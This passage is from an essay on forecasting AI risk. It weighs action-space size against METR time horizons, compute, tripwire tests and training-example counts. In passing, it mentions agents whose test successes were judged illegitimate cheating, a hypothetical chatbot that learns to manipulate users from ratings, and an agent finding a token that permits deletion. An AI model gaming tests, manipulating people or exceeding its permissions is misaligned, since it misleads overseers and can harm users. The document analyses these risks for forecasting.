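The rank correlation depends on d, the difference between a task's rank by size and its rank by date. For n tasks, it is:

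1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For bits per step, the squared differences in the order of the table are 9, 1, 1, 4, 16, 1, 1, 1 and 36. They add up to 70, so the correlation is 1 − 420/720, or 0.42. For bits per episode, the squared differences add up to 88 and the correlation is 0.27. Shuffling nine tasks at random would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.42 about a quarter of the time.

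Changing how a single environment's action space is described can substantially raise or lower the correlation. The table uses AlphaZero's list of 4,672 options for chess. Using the 35 or so legal moves in a typical position instead raises the correlation for bits per step from 0.42 to 0.58. Keeping 4,672 for chess but describing ARC-AGI-3 by its games without a click, which have at most six options, lowers the correlation from 0.42 to 0.20.

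The sample is also hand-picked, and "human level" means different things in different rows. AI had to beat world champions at chess and Dota 2, but only college students at OSWorld. The table leaves out tasks that AI has not mastered, such as household chores, so it can't show whether large action spaces are the reason AI hasn't mastered them. Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about danger, since driving and computer use are the only tasks in the table that offer much opportunity to cause serious harm.

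### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.
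2. Run the agent six times on each task, and check for runs that scored well by cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and find where it crosses 50%.

If h is the time horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks it averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

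An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found roughly the same fivefold gap. On the same curve, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But 99% reliability matters for forecasting danger when an agent gets only one attempt.

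A time horizon roughly measures how long a plan an agent can carry through. Unlike episode length, it doesn't change when someone divides the same work into more steps. It is not the length of time an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has grown faster since. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a fair test of it. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

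*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours. The long-run trend predicted the direction correctly and was too low by only about a factor of two, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. The size of the action space gives no forecast here, because the agents could already run any command.

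### What time horizons leave uncertain

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. They would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

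Most of the problems with measuring time horizons come from long tasks. METR had few of these before the November update, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As models came close to solving the whole set of tasks, small choices in the analysis mattered more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

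Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

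A more serious problem for forecasting is that most of METR's tasks have clear goals and answers a program can check. The November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

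There is a similar gap in real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates of horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

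Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate index of test scores, and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. If a fifth were impossible, an agent could reach 80% only by completing all the rest, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. The direction of the gap is much less doubtful, because Hong's result and METR's own judgement tasks both show a gap in the same direction.

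### Time horizons for different types of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put them roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

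Software agents had by far the longest horizons of the computer-based group, and the car's software was improving most slowly. Nominal size predicts nearly the reverse, because by that measure typing a 20-token command is a far larger choice than clicking on a screen or steering a car.

The format of the observations doesn't explain the gap between screen work and software work either. Horizons were short on both computer-use benchmarks, although OSWorld gave agents images of the screen and WebArena gave them the page structure as text. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks, but METR notes that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena. A more likely explanation is that developers had trained models much more on code than on operating websites and office programs.

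If so, the gap should have closed with practice, and later results allow a rough check. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes. If it had doubled every four months from March 2025, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. That month, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. If every task took the median time and β were 0.6, this would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes.

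Some of that agreement is luck. Nobody has published β for these tasks, and METR warns that estimates from a single overall score can have large errors. But the trend still gave a usable forecast for agents that kept the same mouse and keyboard controls.

METR also found that some obvious measures of size predict difficulty poorly. On several tests of video understanding, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. For one small model, even the length of the segments needed to answer a question had no clear relationship with performance. A longer video gives an agent a much larger observation, but a question about it may still take only a few steps to answer.

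### When ability rises and the interface does not

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

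Agents could already write and run programs in 2025, so new actions can't explain much of this rise. Better supporting software may have contributed, but the three models' results differ by a factor of two within about the same period. A forecast based on the space's nominal size would have predicted no change from 2025 and no difference between the models.

Forecasts based on time horizons are closer but still too low. If success on these projects had followed METR's curve, with β at 0.6 and horizons doubling every four months, the success rate would have risen from 2.5% to roughly 15% in a little over a year. The actual rate was almost three times as high. The curve may be steeper for freelance projects, or progress on them may have been faster than on METR's tasks.

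In cybersecurity, the change in ability was itself dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

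Earlier models could also write and run code, so the size of the action space did not predict the jump. Forecasters extrapolating from earlier scores would have had some warning, but they would have expected this level of ability more than half a year too late, a long delay for anyone who needs that time to repair vulnerable software.

Anthropic's response made sense as a way to limit the model's reach. Restricting who could use the model also limited which systems it would be used on, though it didn't make the model less skilled.

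### Training computation and direct tests

Developers can estimate training computation before training begins. They usually multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six, to get the number of arithmetic operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and doubling the number of parameters would put it above the threshold.

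Training a model with more computation generally improves it, and METR notes that Epoch AI and others have found regular S-shaped curves when they plot benchmark scores against computation. Training computation is therefore a better guide to general ability than a count of actions. But it is a poor guide to which abilities will improve, and the same amount of computation produces more ability as training methods get better. It also doesn't account for changes made after training, such as the switch from fixed tools to one general tool that doubled Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on office tasks.

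Direct tests measure whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes choosing in advance a set of "tripwires", abilities that would require a developer to have strong protections. They include guiding a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating AI research. Each should be tied to a plausible way the ability could cause enormous damage, for example by creating a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion.

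Easy tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology probably can't guide someone through making a biological weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to. Karnofsky therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run. For example, a tester could have the model guide an amateur through a safe project that is as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test could still rule out the danger, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that it is real.

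These tests measure danger far more directly than counting actions. But they are slow and expensive, they can be run only on models that already exist, and they depend on someone having thought of the danger. Karnofsky assumes that AI will act digitally, as a remote worker would, and leaves tasks that depend on physical presence off his list. He thus holds the interface roughly constant and asks what greater skill would add.

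Some thresholds are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI speeding up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra's November 2026 essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. It relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An agent's list of permissions is much easier to publish, although it would have revealed nothing about this risk.

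### How many examples a dangerous task can supply

Another way to forecast is to consider how much practice a task allows. The program EfficientZero reached human-level scores on Atari games after about two hours of play per game. In an online forum discussion of the program, one participant treated those two hours as 1,000 training examples of about seven seconds each. He proposed listing the tasks that would make AI dangerous and asking, for each one, whether anyone could collect 1,000 examples and how long each example would take.

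On this view, AI might be able to learn even very long tasks. If each example took 20,000 hours, 1,000 of them would take 20 million hours, or ten million times as much experience as EfficientZero had. EfficientZero trained for one day on about $10,000 of hardware. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, $10 billion of it running for 100 days would provide ten billion times as much computation.

Another participant objected that many tasks leave no record of the part that matters. An essay on AI safety shows its author's conclusions but not how the author reached them, so a program trained on essays might learn the conclusions without learning to reach new ones. The reply was to choose a task with plentiful feedback, such as a chatbot that talks to hundreds of thousands of people over several months and learns from their satisfaction ratings. The chatbot could become skilled at influencing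 people without anyone intending to build something dangerous.

The amount of practice available to AI in each field explains the order of progress better than the size of the space does. Software and mathematics supply huge numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, and AI has advanced fastest there. Robots get little practice with physical contact, and driverless cars rarely meet the situations that cause fatal crashes. Persuasion involves few kinds of action but offers an almost unlimited supply of conversations, so it deserves more concern than the size of its action space suggests.

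The weakness of counting examples is that it's unclear what counts as one. Seven-second clips from one game are very similar to each other, while 1,000 attempts at different companies' accounts may have little in common. Language models also transfer skills from one task to another, so counting only examples of the whole task would understate the danger. Nobody can collect 1,000 examples of successfully seizing control of a government, but there are millions of examples each of planning, persuasion and programming.

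### Where size still adds information

The table compares what three kinds of forecast would have predicted about changes that did happen.

| Change | Nominal size of the action space | Training computation | Trend in test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | No change | A rise of unknown size | A rise, but probably too small |
| Claude Mythos Preview gets better at exploiting flaws | No change | A rise of unknown size | A rise about seven months later |
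| A general tool replaces fixed tools for office tasks | More can go right or wrong | No change | No change until someone tests the new tool |
| PocketOS's agent finds a token that permits deletion | No change | No change | No change |

Size helps only in the third case, because the agent gained kinds of action it had lacked. Even there, the exact count was useless. Forecasters can therefore best use action spaces by watching for new kinds of action. When someone releases a better interface, evaluators should retest existing models instead of waiting for the next ones.

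Measuring the action and observation space would add most to forecasts about physical systems. METR's tasks consist mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity, Karnofsky's tripwires exclude physical work, and training computation is the same whether or not a model controls a robot. None of these methods would detect that a company had connected an existing model to a warehouse full of machines. A list of what those machines can lift, cut or drive into would at least show that new kinds of injury had become possible.

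New actions can also be an early sign of wider deployment. An agent can't misdirect a payment until someone connects it to a payment system. Tools that let agents act on the outside world have made up a growing share of downloads, and download figures are available monthly, often well before reliable data on accidents. But nobody has measured how long the delay is, or whether more connections lead to proportionately more harm.

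Researchers could test whether knowing what agents can do improves forecasts of accidents. Each year they would record which new kinds of action had come into wide use, predict the accidents that should follow, and compare the predictions with the next year's incident reports. They would have to allow for growth in the number of agents and in their skill. If accidents rose only in line with those two, knowing what the agents could do would not have improved the forecast.
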